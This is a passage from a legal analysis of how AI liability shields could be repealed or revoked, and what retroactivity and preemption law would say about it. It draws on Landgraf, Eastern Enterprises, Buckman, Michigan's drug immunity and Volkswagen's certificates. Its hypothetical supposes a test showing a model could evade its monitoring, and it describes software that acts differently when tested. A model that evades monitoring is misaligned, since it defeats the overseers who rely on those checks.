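The 1991 law said it would "take effect upon enactment", but the Court did not think those words settled whether it applied to earlier conduct. A year earlier, Congress had passed a version that expressly covered pending cases, but the president vetoed it. The Court saw reason to believe that omitting this language had helped the 1991 bill pass. If Congress repealed an AI liability shield without saying whether the repeal covered past conduct, a judge who applied it retroactively might likewise give one side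 in Congress something it had failed to win.

The June victims would argue that the developer owed them reasonable care all along, so the repeal imposes no new duty. Landgraf made almost the same argument. The Court accepted that the harassment was already illegal and that this weakened any complaint of unfairness, but it still refused to apply the new law because the extent of a defendant's liability is an important legal consequence.

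The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hughes Aircraft Company v. United States ex rel. William J. Schumer* (1997) is closer to the AI case, because it concerned the removal of a defense. The False Claims Act lets private people sue, on the government's behalf, companies that have sent it false bills. Until 1986 a company could defeat such a suit by showing that the government already had the information. Congress then narrowed that defense. In 1989 Schumer sued Hughes over bills from 1982 to 1984 for work on the B-2 bomber's radar. The amendment did not change how much Hughes could owe, since the government could always have sued for the same amount. The justices still held unanimously that removing the defense for those bills would be retroactive, and that the lower courts should have dismissed the suit.

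The affirmative defense in the first version of SB 813 would also have defeated a lawsuit entirely. Repealing it would hurt the developer more than the 1986 amendment would have hurt Hughes, because nobody else could sue for the June victims' losses. A December repeal that did not address past conduct would therefore leave the developer's protection for its June conduct in place.

Repealing a weaker protection might be different. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Landgraf* that new rules of procedure often apply to older events, because they regulate the trial rather than the conduct that led to it. The May 2025 version of SB 813 offered only a presumption of reasonable care, so victims could argue that its repeal is a change in procedure. The developer would reply that the presumption might decide whether it owes damages. The Ohio bill's much stronger presumption looks more like the defense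 in *Hughes*.

If Congress passes a silent repeal in May 2028, after the developer has released its product but before the injuries, a court has to decide whether the release or the injuries determine if the repeal applies. The developer would argue for the release and the victims for the injuries. *Hughes* left a similar question open, because both events that might have mattered there came before the amendment. The victims probably have the better argument, since in May the developer could still buy more insurance or withdraw the product.

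State courts decide how far back state statutes reach, and they may protect defendants less than *Hughes* did. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm, describes a ruling under New Jersey's false claims act that revived a lawsuit filed eight years before a 2023 amendment weakened one of the defendants' affirmative defenses. A developer that relied on a state shield could not assume that the state's courts would follow *Hughes*.

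### A repeal that expressly covers the past

Congress can satisfy the first step of *Landgraf* with one sentence, such as one applying the repeal to all injuries since January 1, 2028. The developer would then have to argue that the law is unconstitutional. In *Landgraf* the U.S. Supreme Court called the constitutional obstacles to retroactive civil laws "now modest".

The main obstacle is the Due Process Clause, but it usually requires little of legislatures. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law in which Congress made coal mine operators compensate miners disabled by black lung disease, including miners who had left the industry before the law passed. The operators objected that they had not expected to pay for conduct that was lawful at the time. The Court upheld the law because anyone who challenges economic legislation under the clause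 has to show that the legislature acted arbitrarily and irrationally, and upsetting settled expectations is not enough by itself.

But the Court added that a reason that justifies a law about future conduct may not justify one about past conduct. It would have hesitated to approve the operators' liability as a way to deter or blame them, because they might not have known of the danger or might have relied on a law that did not require them to pay. It accepted the law as a way to spread the cost of the miners' disabilities to those who had profited from their work.

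So the reasons Congress gives for its repeal may matter. A law passed in December cannot deter a silence that began in March, although it might deter other developers. Congress would have a stronger case if it said that the company that profited from the model should bear the losses the model caused. The June developer is also less sympathetic than the mine operators, because it had run the test and knew the result.

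Suppose a second certified developer reported every test and let the certifier into its internal systems, and one of its products also injured someone in June. A general repeal would take away its protection too, even though it had done everything the state asked. Congress could spare it by limiting the repeal to developers that concealed a risk, but the law would then seem to rest more on blame, the justification the Court was reluctant to accept.

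A law that named one developer would also face a challenge as a bill of attainder, a statute that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Legislation* (2019) says courts rarely strike down a law on this ground if it has a valid purpose besides punishment. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a statute that barred federal agencies from using Kaspersky Lab's products. Restoring ordinary damages for the June victims would probably count as compensation rather than punishment. Punitive damages are much riskier, and the Supreme Court warned in *Landgraf* that imposing them retroactively would raise a serious constitutional question.

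How far back a repeal reaches also matters. A repeal enacted in December 2028 would need to reach back six months to cover the June injuries and eleven to cover the original certificate. The Congressional Research Service says that laws reaching back only a year or two generally don't raise serious constitutional concerns, and that the Supreme Court has set no firm limit. A federal appeals court upheld a law that reached back seven years. In 1927 the Supreme Court struck down a tax on a transaction completed twelve years before the law passed. In 1994 it approved a retroactive tax change partly because the period was "modest", but the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* notes that it is unclear whether the period must be modest. If the March test stayed hidden until 2040, Congress would find it much harder to help the June victims.

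Congress also cannot order federal courts to reopen final judgments, as the Supreme Court held in 1995. Suppose some of the victims sue in July 2028, a federal judge dismisses the case because the certificate is in force, and the time for an appeal runs out before December. The repeal would not help them, but people injured in the same accident who waited until February to sue could recover.

### The coal company that had left the industry

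The developer's best precedent is *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a retroactive law in 1998. According to the opinions on FindLaw, Eastern signed every national wage agreement with the miners' union from 1947 to 1964 and left the coal business in 1965. In 1992 Congress created a fund for retired miners' health care and required companies that had signed such agreements to pay for it. The government assigned Eastern the premiums for more than 1,000 retirees who had worked for it before 1966.

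Eastern won by five votes to four, but the five disagreed on why. Justice O'Connor and three colleagues held that the law took Eastern's property without compensation. They stressed how severe and disproportionate the burden was and how far back the law reached. Justice Kennedy thought the Takings Clause did not apply, because the law did not take any particular piece of property. He voted for Eastern because he found the law so retroactive that it violated due process. The four dissenters agreed with him that due process was the right test, but thought the law passed it. The O'Connor Institute's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* notes that the justices who wrote separately warned against O'Connor's takings analysis.

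A developer that lost its liability protection would have trouble arguing that the protection was property. In *Eastern Enterprises*, five of the nine justices thought the Takings Clause did not cover a general obligation to pay money. Justice Breyer asked why, if it did, an ordinary tax would not also be a taking. A defense against lawsuits is even less like land or a bank account than the money Eastern had to pay.

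The June developer would have a much weaker fairness argument than Eastern had. Congress would be reaching back months rather than 35 years, the developer would still be in the business, and it would pay only for harm its own product had caused. When the aluminum company Alcan relied on *Eastern Enterprises* to avoid paying for a hazardous waste cleanup, a federal court refused to dismiss the case, partly because Alcan's own past actions were linked to the environmental harm.

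The dissenters asked what the parties had reasonably expected. Justice Stevens believed the coal companies and the miners had an implicit understanding that the miners would get health benefits for life, so Eastern could not claim to be surprised. Other certified developers might have a stronger argument about their expectations than Eastern did, because the state would have invited them to rely on the shield. The developer that hid the March test could hardly say it expected the state to protect it if anyone found out.

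Justice Thomas, who joined O'Connor's opinion, also said he would be willing to reconsider a limit on the Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws. Since 1798, the Court has applied that ban only to punishment. If the Court ever extended it to civil laws, Congress might be unable to repeal a shield retroactively, no matter how clearly it wrote the law.

### When an agency acts

An agency has less freedom than Congress because it has only the powers Congress gave it. *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned how Medicare, the federal health program for older people, calculated hospitals' wage costs. The secretary of health and human services changed the formula in 1981. A court threw out the change in 1983 because the secretary had skipped the required public comment. In 1984 the secretary readopted the formula, effective from 1981, and demanded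 more than $2 million back from seven hospitals.

The Court ruled unanimously for the hospitals, holding that a general power to write rules does not include the power to write retroactive ones unless Congress expressly grants it. If the AI statute gives an agency only ordinary rulemaking power, the agency might issue a rule in December 2028 that certificates are invalid from the day a developer conceals a test, and apply it to concealment since January. Under *Bowen*, the agency could not apply that rule to the June injuries. If it had adopted the same rule in December 2027, the rule would have been in force before the concealment began, and *Bowen* would not prevent the agency from applying it.

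*Bowen* concerned general rules, while revoking one developer's certificate is a decision about an individual case. The Court distinguished the two when it read the Medicare statute's provision for "suitable retroactive corrective adjustments" as permission to correct a single hospital's payments but not to rewrite the formula for all hospitals. An AI statute could similarly let an agency backdate the revocation of one developer's certificate. If the statute didn't grant that power, a court might well be suspicious of a backdated order, because the Court in *Bowen* quoted an earlier opinion that called the power to make adjustments for the past "drastic".

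Congress has since given Medicare officials a narrow power of this kind. According to the law firm Akin Gump, they may apply a substantive rule change retroactively only if this is necessary to comply with the statute or if not doing so would be contrary to the public interest. The second ground would be very broad in an AI statute, because after a large accident an official could nearly always say that the public interest required the developer to pay. A drafter who wanted to reassure insurers would allow backdating only in cases involving a specified fact, such as knowing concealment, and would state its effective date.

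Even a revocation that affects only the future needs a reasoned explanation. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court reviewed the Trump administration's decision to end DACA, a program that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work. Recipients had enrolled in degree programs, started businesses and bought homes. The government argued that nobody could rely on DACA, because it granted permission for only two years at a time and expressly conferred no rights. The Court ruled, five to four, that these terms might weaken the recipients' reliance, but that the department had to consider that reliance before ending the program. The department could still decide that other considerations mattered more.

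If a federal agency revoked the developer's certificate in December 2028, *Regents* would require the agency to consider who had relied on the certificate. The developer that hid the March test has a poor claim, which the agency could probably address in a paragraph. A hospital that bought the certified model in good faith deserves more attention, and the agency might give it time to find a replacement. The agency must weigh these interests and explain its decision, which slows it down but does not guarantee anyone's protection.

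*Regents* applies to federal agencies, so it would not have bound a private certifier under the 2025 versions of SB 813. The certifier's power would have come from the statute and its own rules, and nothing in the bill let it backdate a withdrawal.

### The accounting promise to savings banks

A developer may also argue that the government made it a promise in addition to passing a law. The leading case is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, hundreds of savings banks failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits did not have enough money to close them all, so regulators asked healthier banks and outside investors to take over the failing ones.

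The regulators offered favorable accounting to persuade buyers to take over failing savings banks, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996) explains. Suppose a failing bank owes its depositors $500 million and has assets worth only $450 million (invented figures). A buyer that takes on both has a $50 million shortfall. The regulators let buyers record such a shortfall as an asset called supervisory goodwill and count it toward the reserves that every savings bank had to hold, so a buyer could meet the requirements on paper.

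In 1989 Congress passed a law that barred savings banks from counting this goodwill. In the example, $50 million of the buyer's reserves would disappear, although nothing about its business had changed. Three banks sued the government for breach of contract. Regulators seized and liquidated two of them because they no longer met the requirements, and the third survived by raising private money.

The government argued that it could not have bargained away Congress's power to change the law, at least not without saying so in unmistakable terms. It also argued that a general law passed for the public good could not count as a breach of contract. Justice Souter's lead opinion rejected both defenses. The banks said the government had agreed to bear the cost if the rules changed, much as an insurer does, so they sought damages and did not try to stop Congress from changing the rules. According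 to the Federalist Society's *United States v. Winstar*, seven justices in three separate opinions rejected all of the government's defenses.

The decision was expensive for the government to litigate. In 2006, 17 years after the law passed, the U.S. Department of Justice counted about 122 related cases, of which roughly 33 were still pending. Not every buyer won. In the case the department was then defending, the courts held that any breach had not been material and that refunding the buyer's investment would give it a windfall.

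### When a shield is a contract

American courts presume that a statute is a policy the legislature can change, not a contract with everyone who benefits. SB 813 would have been hard to read as a contract, because it offered the same defense to anyone whose model was certified, the state signed nothing, and no clause promised that the law would stay the same. Submitting to audits to qualify for the defense probably wouldn't have given a developer a contract either, since Congress can repeal a tax break even after businesses have spent money to qualify for it.

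Besides the statute, each savings bank had a specific commitment that it had negotiated with regulators in return for taking on a failing bank's debts in a particular merger. An AI developer could get a similar commitment if the government signed an agreement with it. Suppose that in January 2028 a federal agency with the power to do so promises to cover the developer's losses if Congress repeals the shield, and the developer agrees to let government testers into its internal systems for five years. In December Congress repeals the shield retroactively to January, and the June victims win $200 million. The developer has to pay them, but it can then sue the government for $200 million.

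Under *Winstar*, the victims could therefore still be compensated, but taxpayers would bear the cost. A legislature that knew this might keep the shield.

However, the developer's silence could defeat its claim. If the agreement required it to report dangerous test results, it broke the agreement in March, nine months before Congress acted. Under ordinary contract law, a party in material breach usually cannot make the other side perform. The agreement should state that concealing a safety finding is a material breach, since otherwise the developer and the government would argue for years over whether it is.

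It is less clear whether a certificate alone could be a contract. Investors in another savings bank sued, arguing that regulators' approval of their purchase had created a contract, and a trial court awarded them their entire investment. The court of appeals reversed the award without deciding whether the approval had created a contract, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Castle v. United States*. To avoid leaving the question to the courts, a cautious legislature could state in the statute that a certificate is not a contract and that the protection may be repealed at any time. Insurers would then rely less on the protection, for the reasons that supporters of lasting protection give.

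States have to be more careful than Congress about what they sign, because the Constitution forbids them to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts" and has no matching clause for the federal government. If California signed an agreement protecting a developer and then repealed the protection, the developer could argue that the repeal was invalid, instead of only asking for damages.

### The German rule

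Germany has a general statute on withdrawing official decisions, which a German drafter could build on. The German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Administrative Procedures Act* (1976) explains that the act replaced principles scattered across regulations, internal guidelines and court rulings. Under the act, whether an authority can undo a decision retroactively depends on whether the decision was lawful. An authority may withdraw an unlawful decision back to the day it was made (section 48), but it can usually revoke a lawful one only for the future (section 49).

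The table applies these rules to an imaginary liability certificate issued by a German authority in January 2028. It assumes that the certificate does not count as a payment or a similar material benefit, for which the act has special rules.

| What happened | Section | How far back the authority can go | Is the developer compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate was unlawful, and the developer got it by deception or with substantially incorrect or incomplete information | 48 | January 2028 | No |
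| The certificate was unlawful because the authority made a mistake that the developer could not have been expected to notice | 48 | January 2028 | Yes, if its reliance deserves protection |
| The certificate was lawful, but the developer later broke an obligation attached to it | 49 | The date of revocation | No |
| The certificate was lawful, but the facts changed or revocation is needed to prevent serious public harm | 49 | The date of revocation | Yes, if its reliance deserves protection |

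On the original facts, the developer told the truth in January, so the authority issued the certificate lawfully. The developer broke an obligation by staying silent in March, and the authority can revoke the certificate in December, but the developer keeps its protection for June. The result is the same under SB 813's first version.

If the developer had run the test in December 2027 and left it out of its application, section 48 could apply. The authority would first have to show that the certificate was unlawful, presumably because a developer with that test result did not qualify for one. After that, incomplete information is enough, even if the developer did not mean to deceive anyone, and this is easier to prove than fraud under the SAFETY Act.

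The authority also has to act in time, normally within one year of learning the facts that justify withdrawal. If it learned of the test in October 2028, a decision in December 2028 would be well within the limit. The limit does not apply to certificates obtained by deception, threats or bribery, but it does apply when a developer merely gave incomplete information. Such a developer could avoid withdrawal if the authority waited too long.

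The rules for payments of money are stricter. If a recipient breaks an obligation attached to a lawful subsidy, section 49 lets the authority revoke the subsidy retroactively, and the recipient has to return the money with interest. A liability shield resembles a subsidy because it saves the developer money at the victims' expense. If a drafter treated the shield as a subsidy, the authority could backdate the December revocation to March, and the June victims could sue.

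Under German law, a developer that lost a lawful certificate because the facts had changed could claim compensation for the harm it suffered by relying on the certificate, even if it had no contract with the government. In the United States, a developer without a contract would normally get nothing. The German approach is fairer to honest developers, but it makes revocation more expensive, and an authority with a small budget might delay it.

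### Recalled and withdrawn medical devices

American courts have dealt with a shield of this kind in lawsuits over medical devices. The riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, need premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that this approval protects manufacturers from many state-law claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, these include claims of strict liability and of negligence in design, testing and manufacturing, to the extent that they would impose requirements different from or additional to the FDA's. Patients may still bring "parallel claims", which accuse the manufacturer of breaking the FDA's requirements.

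*Riegel* did not settle whether a manufacturer keeps its protection when it recalls a product that turns out to be dangerous. Faegre Drinker's *What's Legal After Riegel* describes two early decisions that differed sharply on whether an FDA-ordered recall takes back the approval. In one, a federal court in Minnesota held that manufacturers keep their protection for recalled devices. The ruling ended hundreds of claims over Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart.

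Many courts have since agreed with the Minnesota court. Baird (2024), a lawyer who writes briefs for device manufacturers, collects cases in which patients lost although the manufacturer had recalled the device. In 2023 and 2024, federal courts in California and Alabama ruled against patients whose defibrillators had been recalled because the batteries might run down too soon. One reason is that the FDA uses the word "recall" loosely. A recall can mean a new label or a letter to doctors, and the device's approval remains in force until the FDA withdraws it under a separate procedure.

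Another court applied the same reasoning to a device the manufacturer had improved. The patient argued that the older version lost its protection when the FDA approved a newer one. According to Goodwin's *Medical Device Preemption After Riegel* (2009), the court said the older approval would stand until the FDA took steps to withdraw it and gave the manufacturer notice and a hearing. If courts treated AI certificates this way, a developer that updated its model every week could keep its protection for an old version it knew to be worse, unless the statute made each update replace the previous certificate.

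The June victims would be in a similar position after the test came to light in October. If the developer pulled its model that month, the certificate would remain in force until December. Pulling the model would not prove that the developer had broken a term, because courts in the device cases require the patient to name a specific federal requirement, show that the manufacturer violated it, and connect the violation to the injury. The victims might also be unable to use the withdrawal of the model as evidence of fault. Baird notes that courts can exclude evidence of a recall under the rule that excludes evidence of repairs made after an accident.

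Patients have won some of these arguments. In *Rollins v. St. Jude Medical*, a 2008 case, a federal court in Louisiana let a patient pursue a manufacturing-defect claim based on a recall, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog's *New Medical Device Preemption Scorecard* (2008). Goodwin describes an artificial hip case in which the judge rejected the manufacturer's preemption defense. These patients did not need the FDA to withdraw anything, because a claim that the manufacturer broke the terms of its approval works much like a condition built into the protection.

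Formal withdrawal of a device's approval differs from a recall, and its effect on protection for earlier injuries is unclear. Baird cites no decision about a device whose approval the FDA had formally withdrawn. The protection comes from federal requirements that applied when the manufacturer made and sold the device, which suggests that a later withdrawal would not remove it. But a patient could argue that the FDA should never have approved the device, especially if the manufacturer had withheld test results from the agency. A drafter of an AI shield can avoid this uncertainty by stating whether withdrawing a certificate affects protection for injuries that have already happened, and from what date.

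## Protection obtained by hiding a risk

Almost nobody defends protection for a developer that lied to get it. The SAFETY Act has an exception for fraud, Ball would exclude deceitful developers, and the RISE Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate as *S. 2081* (2025), would preserve state-law fraud claims. The dispute is over who decides whether a developer lied and what the victims have to prove. Drug and medical device makers have litigated both questions in American courts since the 1990s. In Michigan, that litigation left patients with a fraud exception they could rarely use.

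### Bone screws and the FDA

In 1984 AcroMed asked the FDA to clear its bone screws for use in the spine. The FDA refused, and it refused again in 1985 because the device posed potential risks that other spinal devices did not. AcroMed and its consultant, the Buckman Company, then split the device into plates and screws, renamed the parts, and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA agreed in February 1986. Doctors may use a device for purposes the FDA has not approved, and surgeons put the screws into patients' spines.

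About 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many patients claimed that AcroMed and Buckman had deceived the FDA about the purpose of the screws, and that the screws would otherwise never have reached the market. In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the patients, and seven held that federal law preempts claims of this kind. The seven reasoned that federal law governs a company's relationship with the FDA from start to finish, and that the FDA can choose how to respond to a lie, including by investigation, civil penalties, seizure of the device or criminal prosecution. They also reasoned that a jury that punished the same lie might upset the agency's balance between keeping devices safe and getting them to patients quickly. Companies might also send the FDA a large number of documents it did not want, fearing that a jury would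 later find they had disclosed too little.

Justices Stevens and Thomas agreed only with the result. The FDA knew about the allegations and had not removed the screws, so the patients could not prove that an honest application would have kept the screws off the market. If the FDA had found fraud and removed the screws, Stevens would have let the patients sue, because the jury would not have had to guess what the agency would have done.

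The claim in *Buckman* was unusual because the only wrong the patients alleged was deceiving the agency. Someone injured by an AI product would normally claim that the developer was careless, and would bring up the deception only to overcome the liability protection. Two federal appeals courts disagreed over whether *Buckman* applies when a plaintiff raises deception only for that purpose.

### Michigan's fraud exception

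Until 1995, Michigan treated compliance with government standards as evidence that a drug manufacturer had been careful, much as California will now treat AI audits. The legislature then made manufacturers immune from liability for FDA-approved drugs, as long as the drug and its label complied with the approval when they left the manufacturer's control. The law made exceptions for bribery and fraud. The fraud exception applied if, before the event that caused the injury, the manufacturer had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information that federal law required it to submit, and the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval had it received accurate information.

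Unlike the SAFETY Act's exception, Michigan's also covered information that would have led the FDA to withdraw an approval it had already given. If an AI liability shield had the same exception, it could apply to the developer's silence in March 2028.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, made the exception much harder to use. Julia Garcia took the painkiller Duract in 1997, suffered liver failure and needed a transplant. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories*, Judge Cornelia Kennedy (2004) held that *Buckman* prevents a patient from asking a court to find fraud on the FDA, even when the patient needs that finding only to overcome a liability shield. The exception would still apply if the federal government itself had found fraud, but Garcia lost because it had made no such finding.

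Garcia also argued that if the exception failed, the immunity should fail with it. The court disagreed. It thought Michigan's legislators, who had worried about the cost and availability of drugs, would have preferred immunity without a fully working exception to no immunity at all. Kennedy wrote that this did not give companies a license to commit fraud, because the federal government could still prosecute them. But a prosecution would not pay for a patient's liver transplant, and companies now had stronger immunity than the legislature had passed.

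A later Sixth Circuit case is closer to the March test. Patients who had taken the psoriasis drug Raptiva, two of whom developed lymphoma, alleged that its manufacturer had withheld safety data after the FDA approved it. They tried to avoid the fraud exception by arguing that a company that withholds such data is no longer complying with its approval. In *Marsh et al. v. Genentech et al* (2012), Judge Moore rejected the argument because it still required a court to decide whether the company had given the FDA the required data. The same year, the Fifth Circuit largely followed *Garcia* in a case about a similar Texas law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2021) later discussed the Texas and Michigan laws together.

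The Second Circuit, in New York, read Michigan's statute differently. A group of Michigan residents had taken Rezulin, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1997 and the manufacturer withdrew in March 2000 after reports of liver damage. They had sued in Michigan and California, but a judicial panel sent their cases to New York with similar ones. In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006), Judge Calabresi let them go ahead, for three reasons:

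- Michigan was not policing lies to the FDA. It was deciding when injured residents could sue, as states have always done, so courts should presume that Congress did not mean to interfere.
- The patients relied on duties that a manufacturer owes its customers, and these are older than the FDA's disclosure rules.
- The FDA's approval mattered only because the manufacturer used it as a defense, so fraud was not part of what the patients had to prove to establish their claim.

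Calabresi also doubted that the exception would flood the FDA with documents. In states without a shield, juries can hear evidence that a company misled the agency, so companies already have a reason to send it too much.

The blogger Bexis (2011), a lawyer who defends drug companies, complained that *Desiano* looked at the form of the lawsuit and ignored the substance of *Buckman*. That is partly right, because in both cases a jury might have to decide what the FDA would have done with accurate information. But the patients' lawyers had a good answer, which Public Citizen's *U.S. Supreme Court Ruling in Pre-emption Case Victory for Rezulin Patients* summarizes. Michigan had assumed that a company with FDA approval had taken proper care of its patients, and that assumption no longer has any basis if the company was dishonest with the FDA. Likewise, certification gives no basis for assuming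 that an AI developer took proper care if the developer hid a test from its certifier.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the disagreement in *Warner-Lambert Co. v. Kent* (2008), but the justices split four to four. Chief Justice Roberts did not take part. The New York Times reported that he owned between $5,001 and $50,000 of stock in Pfizer, the manufacturer's parent company. A tie leaves the lower court's decision in place without setting a precedent, so a patient's rights under the same statute depended on which court heard the case. The Rezulin patients could continue in New York, while *Garcia* still applied in federal courts in Michigan.

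### Michigan's repeal

Michigan's shield blocked many claims. Knutson and Sweet (2024), who defend drug companies, cite a federal judge's 2022 dismissal of 197 cases over heartburn drugs. According to Michigan Public (2023), Michigan patients were also dropped from a suit against AstraZeneca over a heartburn drug linked to kidney injuries, and the company then settled the suit for $425 million. In 2011 Michigan's attorney general accused Merck of misrepresenting the safety of the painkiller Vioxx to the state's Medicaid program and tried to recover $20 million, but a state appeals court ruled that the shield barred the suit.

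The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate* (2024), a staff analysis, records the argument over the fraud exception. Defenders of the immunity said the exception already dealt with bad actors. Critics replied that intentional misrepresentation is hard to prove in a civil suit. They also said federal agencies are reluctant to pursue it, because a conviction would stop a manufacturer from selling to Medicare and Medicaid. If the critics were right, *Garcia* made patients depend on a finding that officials had good reason not to make.

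Michigan's repeal of the immunity took effect on February 13, 2024. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 285* (2023), a company that complied with the relevant safety standards, or whose product a safety agency approved, still gets a rebuttable presumption that it is not liable. The act does not mention earlier injuries, but according to the staff analysis, nobody can base a future claim on harm suffered while the immunity was in force. Knutson and Sweet agree, because Michigan courts look first for clear evidence that the legislature meant a law to apply retroactively. They also quote a 2021 decision in which the state's supreme court refused to "rewrite history as to the duty defendant owed plaintiff".

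In October 2024, a federal judge in Illinois applied the old immunity to the claim of a woman who was injured in Michigan before the repeal. Reed Smith's *Michigan Repeal Of Product Liability Protection Is Not Retroactive* (2024) treats the decision as confirmation that the repeal is not retroactive. But the woman had also sued before the repeal, so the decision does not settle whether the immunity applies when someone is injured before the repeal and sues after it. The June 2028 victims would be in that position if a state repealed its liability protection for AI developers in December and they sued in February.

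The repeal therefore did little for patients who were already injured. Michigan gives people three years to bring a product liability claim, counted from the date of the wrong, not its discovery. Even a patient injured the day before the repeal has only until February 2027 to sue, and would probably still have to satisfy the old fraud exception.

### Lying to a state body

*Buckman* protects a federal agency's control over its own approvals, so it should matter much less to a liability shield that a state runs. Under the first version of SB 813, a developer that hid a test from its certifier would not have deceived a federal agency or broken a federal disclosure rule. California could therefore have let a jury decide whether the developer had lied, and even a court that followed *Garcia* would have had little reason to object.

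A state can lose this advantage by relying on a federal approval. Illinois's SB 3444 accepted access agreements with a federal agency. If it had also denied protection to developers that hid test results from that agency, a developer accused of hiding them would have cited *Garcia*, and the victims might have had to wait for the agency to find that the developer had misled it. To avoid this, the drafter could require developers to send the same results to a state office and make protection depend on being truthful with that office.

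If Congress created the shield, it could choose who decides whether a developer defrauded the certifier. *Buckman* rests on the justices' view of what Congress wanted, so one sentence in the statute allowing courts to find such fraud would be enough. Omitting that sentence would be risky. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held, seven to two, that people cannot sue a pesticide maker under state law for omitting a cancer warning if the EPA approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). That ruling relied on an express clause in the pesticide statute. If Congress wrote a similar clause for AI certificates and did not mention concealment, the victims of a dishonest developer would have to overcome both that clause and *Buckman*.

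### Agency or court

The best argument for leaving the decision to the body that issued the certificate is that it knows its own standards. One finding would also apply to every victim. In *Kent*, the Justice Department wanted to leave findings of fraud to the FDA, and pointed out in its brief that the FDA had a policy for dealing with false statements in drug applications. Anyone could also petition the FDA to act, as the department noted, but a petition would not compensate the person who filed it.

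The body that issued the certificate also has its own interests. An agency that announces it was deceived draws attention to its approval of a dangerous product. A private certifier might be glad to disclose the deception, since this shifts the blame to the developer, or it might keep quiet to avoid losing a client.

In court, the victims can start the case themselves and demand the developer's documents. But as Stevens pointed out, a jury may have to guess how officials would have reacted to information they never saw. A drafter could combine the two approaches by giving the licensing body 180 days from the start of a lawsuit to say whether the developer had deceived its certifier. The court would give that finding heavy weight, or decide the question itself if the licensing body missed the deadline. The June victims, who sue in February 2029, would then wait for the licensing body until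 August at the latest.

Some older laws avoid this guesswork by defining what an approval covers. If the developer's product or the danger it posed falls outside that definition, a court does not have to decide whether anyone committed fraud.

### Cars that differ from the application

Before selling a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs an EPA certificate that the design meets emission limits. The manufacturer describes the engine and its emission controls in the application. Under the EPA's regulations, the certificate covers a car only if the car matches that description "in all material respects". Otherwise the car is uncertified from the day it leaves the factory and selling it breaks the law, even if the EPA has not revoked the certificate and nobody has proved intent to deceive.

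On September 18, 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and fully turned on the emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had not described the software when it applied for the cars' EPA certificates, so the EPA argued that the certificates did not cover them. By the time the U.S. government sued in January 2016, the accusations covered nearly 600,000 cars.

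The maximum penalty was $37,500 for each uncertified car, or about $18 billion for the original 482,000. Volkswagen settled before a trial could test the EPA's argument. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion, most of it on buying back or modifying cars and compensating their owners. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and about $1.5 billion for civil claims. Owners could keep driving their cars, which suggests that a statute can withdraw a developer's protection without harming a hospital that bought its model in good faith.

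The EPA can also cancel certificates, and its rules for off-road diesel engines give it two ways to do so. If a manufacturer gives false or incomplete information, the EPA can revoke the certificate, which stops further sales but does not affect engines the manufacturer no longer has. If the manufacturer did it intentionally, the EPA can void the certificate. The EPA then treats the certificate as though it had never existed, and the manufacturer is liable for every engine already sold under it.

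Suppose an AI certificate worked like the one for cars, and the developer's application in January 2028 said that its monitoring could detect harmful behavior by the product. If the March test had shown that this product could evade monitoring, the product would not match the application, and the certificate would not cover the June injuries, even though the developer believed what it wrote in January. The certificate would not be void, because the developer had not intentionally submitted anything false. In the original example, however, the developer tested an unreleased model. The product that caused the June injuries might match its description, in which case the developer would keep its protection despite its silence about the test.

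An emission certificate permits a company to sell cars but does not shield it from private lawsuits, so someone drafting an AI liability law could borrow only the certificate's way of defining what it covers. Even that would be harder to apply to AI, because an inspector can compare a car's parts with a list, but a developer cannot list everything its model might do. A developer's application for protection would need claims that someone could check, such as that its monitoring catches at least 95% of evasion attempts in a specified test.

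### Permits that cover only disclosed pollution

The federal Clean Water Act bans the discharge of pollutants into rivers and streams without a permit. A company that complies with its permit generally cannot be sued under the act, a rule known as the permit shield. A permit cannot list every substance in a factory's wastewater, so courts have had to decide whether the shield covers unlisted substances.

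In *Piney Run Preservation Association v. County Commissioners of Carroll County* (2001), the Fourth Circuit considered a Maryland sewage plant that released warm water into a stream. Heat counts as a pollutant under the Clean Water Act, but the plant's permit did not list it. The court held that the act's permit shield, which protects permit holders from liability, covers an unlisted pollutant if the holder has followed the permit and the act's disclosure rules, and if officials could reasonably have contemplated the discharge when they granted the permit. Maryland's officials knew that the plant would release heat, so the county won.

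In 2014 the same court denied the shield to A & G Coal, a Virginia mining company that had not mentioned selenium in its application. The company said it had not known that it would discharge any, but the court said it was the applicant's job to find out.

Under a similar rule for AI, the developer's protection against the June victims' claims would depend on whether the certifier, when it issued the certificate in January, had considered the danger that later injured them. Suppose they were injured because a model evaded its monitoring. If the developer had raised that possibility in its application and the certifier had accepted the risk, the developer would be covered, unless the rules also required it to report later findings such as the March test. If nobody had raised the possibility, the developer would not be covered for that kind of accident, but it would still be covered for injuries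 caused by an unrelated flaw that had been disclosed.

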